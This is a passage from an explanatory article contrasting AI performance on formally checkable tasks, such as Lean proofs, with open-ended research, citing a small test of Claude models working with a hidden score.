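Even so, a proof is a very different task from a change to a codebase like nanochat. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs have versions for Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical arguments. A trivial Lean proof looks like this:

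```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states the claim that the order of addition doesn't matter. Everything after `:=` is the proof, and Lean accepts any proof that works, however long, repetitive or ugly. The claim and the definitions behind it contain every requirement, so the model doesn't have to follow private conventions or an author's unstated preferences. People still have to check that the formal claim matches the question they meant to ask, but they can do that without reading the proof.

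| | A proof in Lean | A change to nanochat |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Lean accepts the argument | The code works and Karpathy wants to keep it |
| Unstated requirements | None, once the claim is correct | Many |
| Unnecessary length | Does no harm to validity | Defeats the purpose of the project |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Computing time | A person's time, unless a script can judge it |

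Proofs also take human effort to assess when there is no formal check. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it.

Automatic checking can't fully explain originality in mathematics, because the speedrun also has a numerical target and agents still found no fundamentally new method there. One difference is that a new training method has to beat methods people have tuned for years, while any valid proof is enough. Mathematicians can also check an argument step by step, but a new optimizer may show its value only after an expensive and noisy training run, and perhaps only after someone retunes the rest of the training setup. The models also differed, since OpenAI's October results came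 from an internal model and the speedrun studies mostly used public models on modest budgets.

### Research without a clear target

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The mathematical proofs and the complaints about research judgment at OpenAI both fit this description. Karpathy has a similar view, that models are strongest where a computer can check the result.

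Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, drew a similar line within AI research as a guest on Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to a Chinese summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he separated research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. His example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games when Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict the next token of large amounts of text. O'Neill attributed that choice to human intuition, not optimization. An agent told to get a higher score in a game would have had no reason to make that choice, however well it wrote unfamiliar code.

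In a small test on four of the TasteVal problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that there was a score but not how it worked, and withheld the data that models normally use to check their progress.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Both models lost at least half their efficiency. They usually responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but results on that part were often a poor guide to the real score.

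Whether the gap is growing depends on how you measure it. The newer model lost more efficiency in absolute terms, but it kept about 49% of it, compared with 40% for the older model. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with humans is also unfair to the models, because the human experts could see the score. With the score hidden, they might have slowed down just as much.
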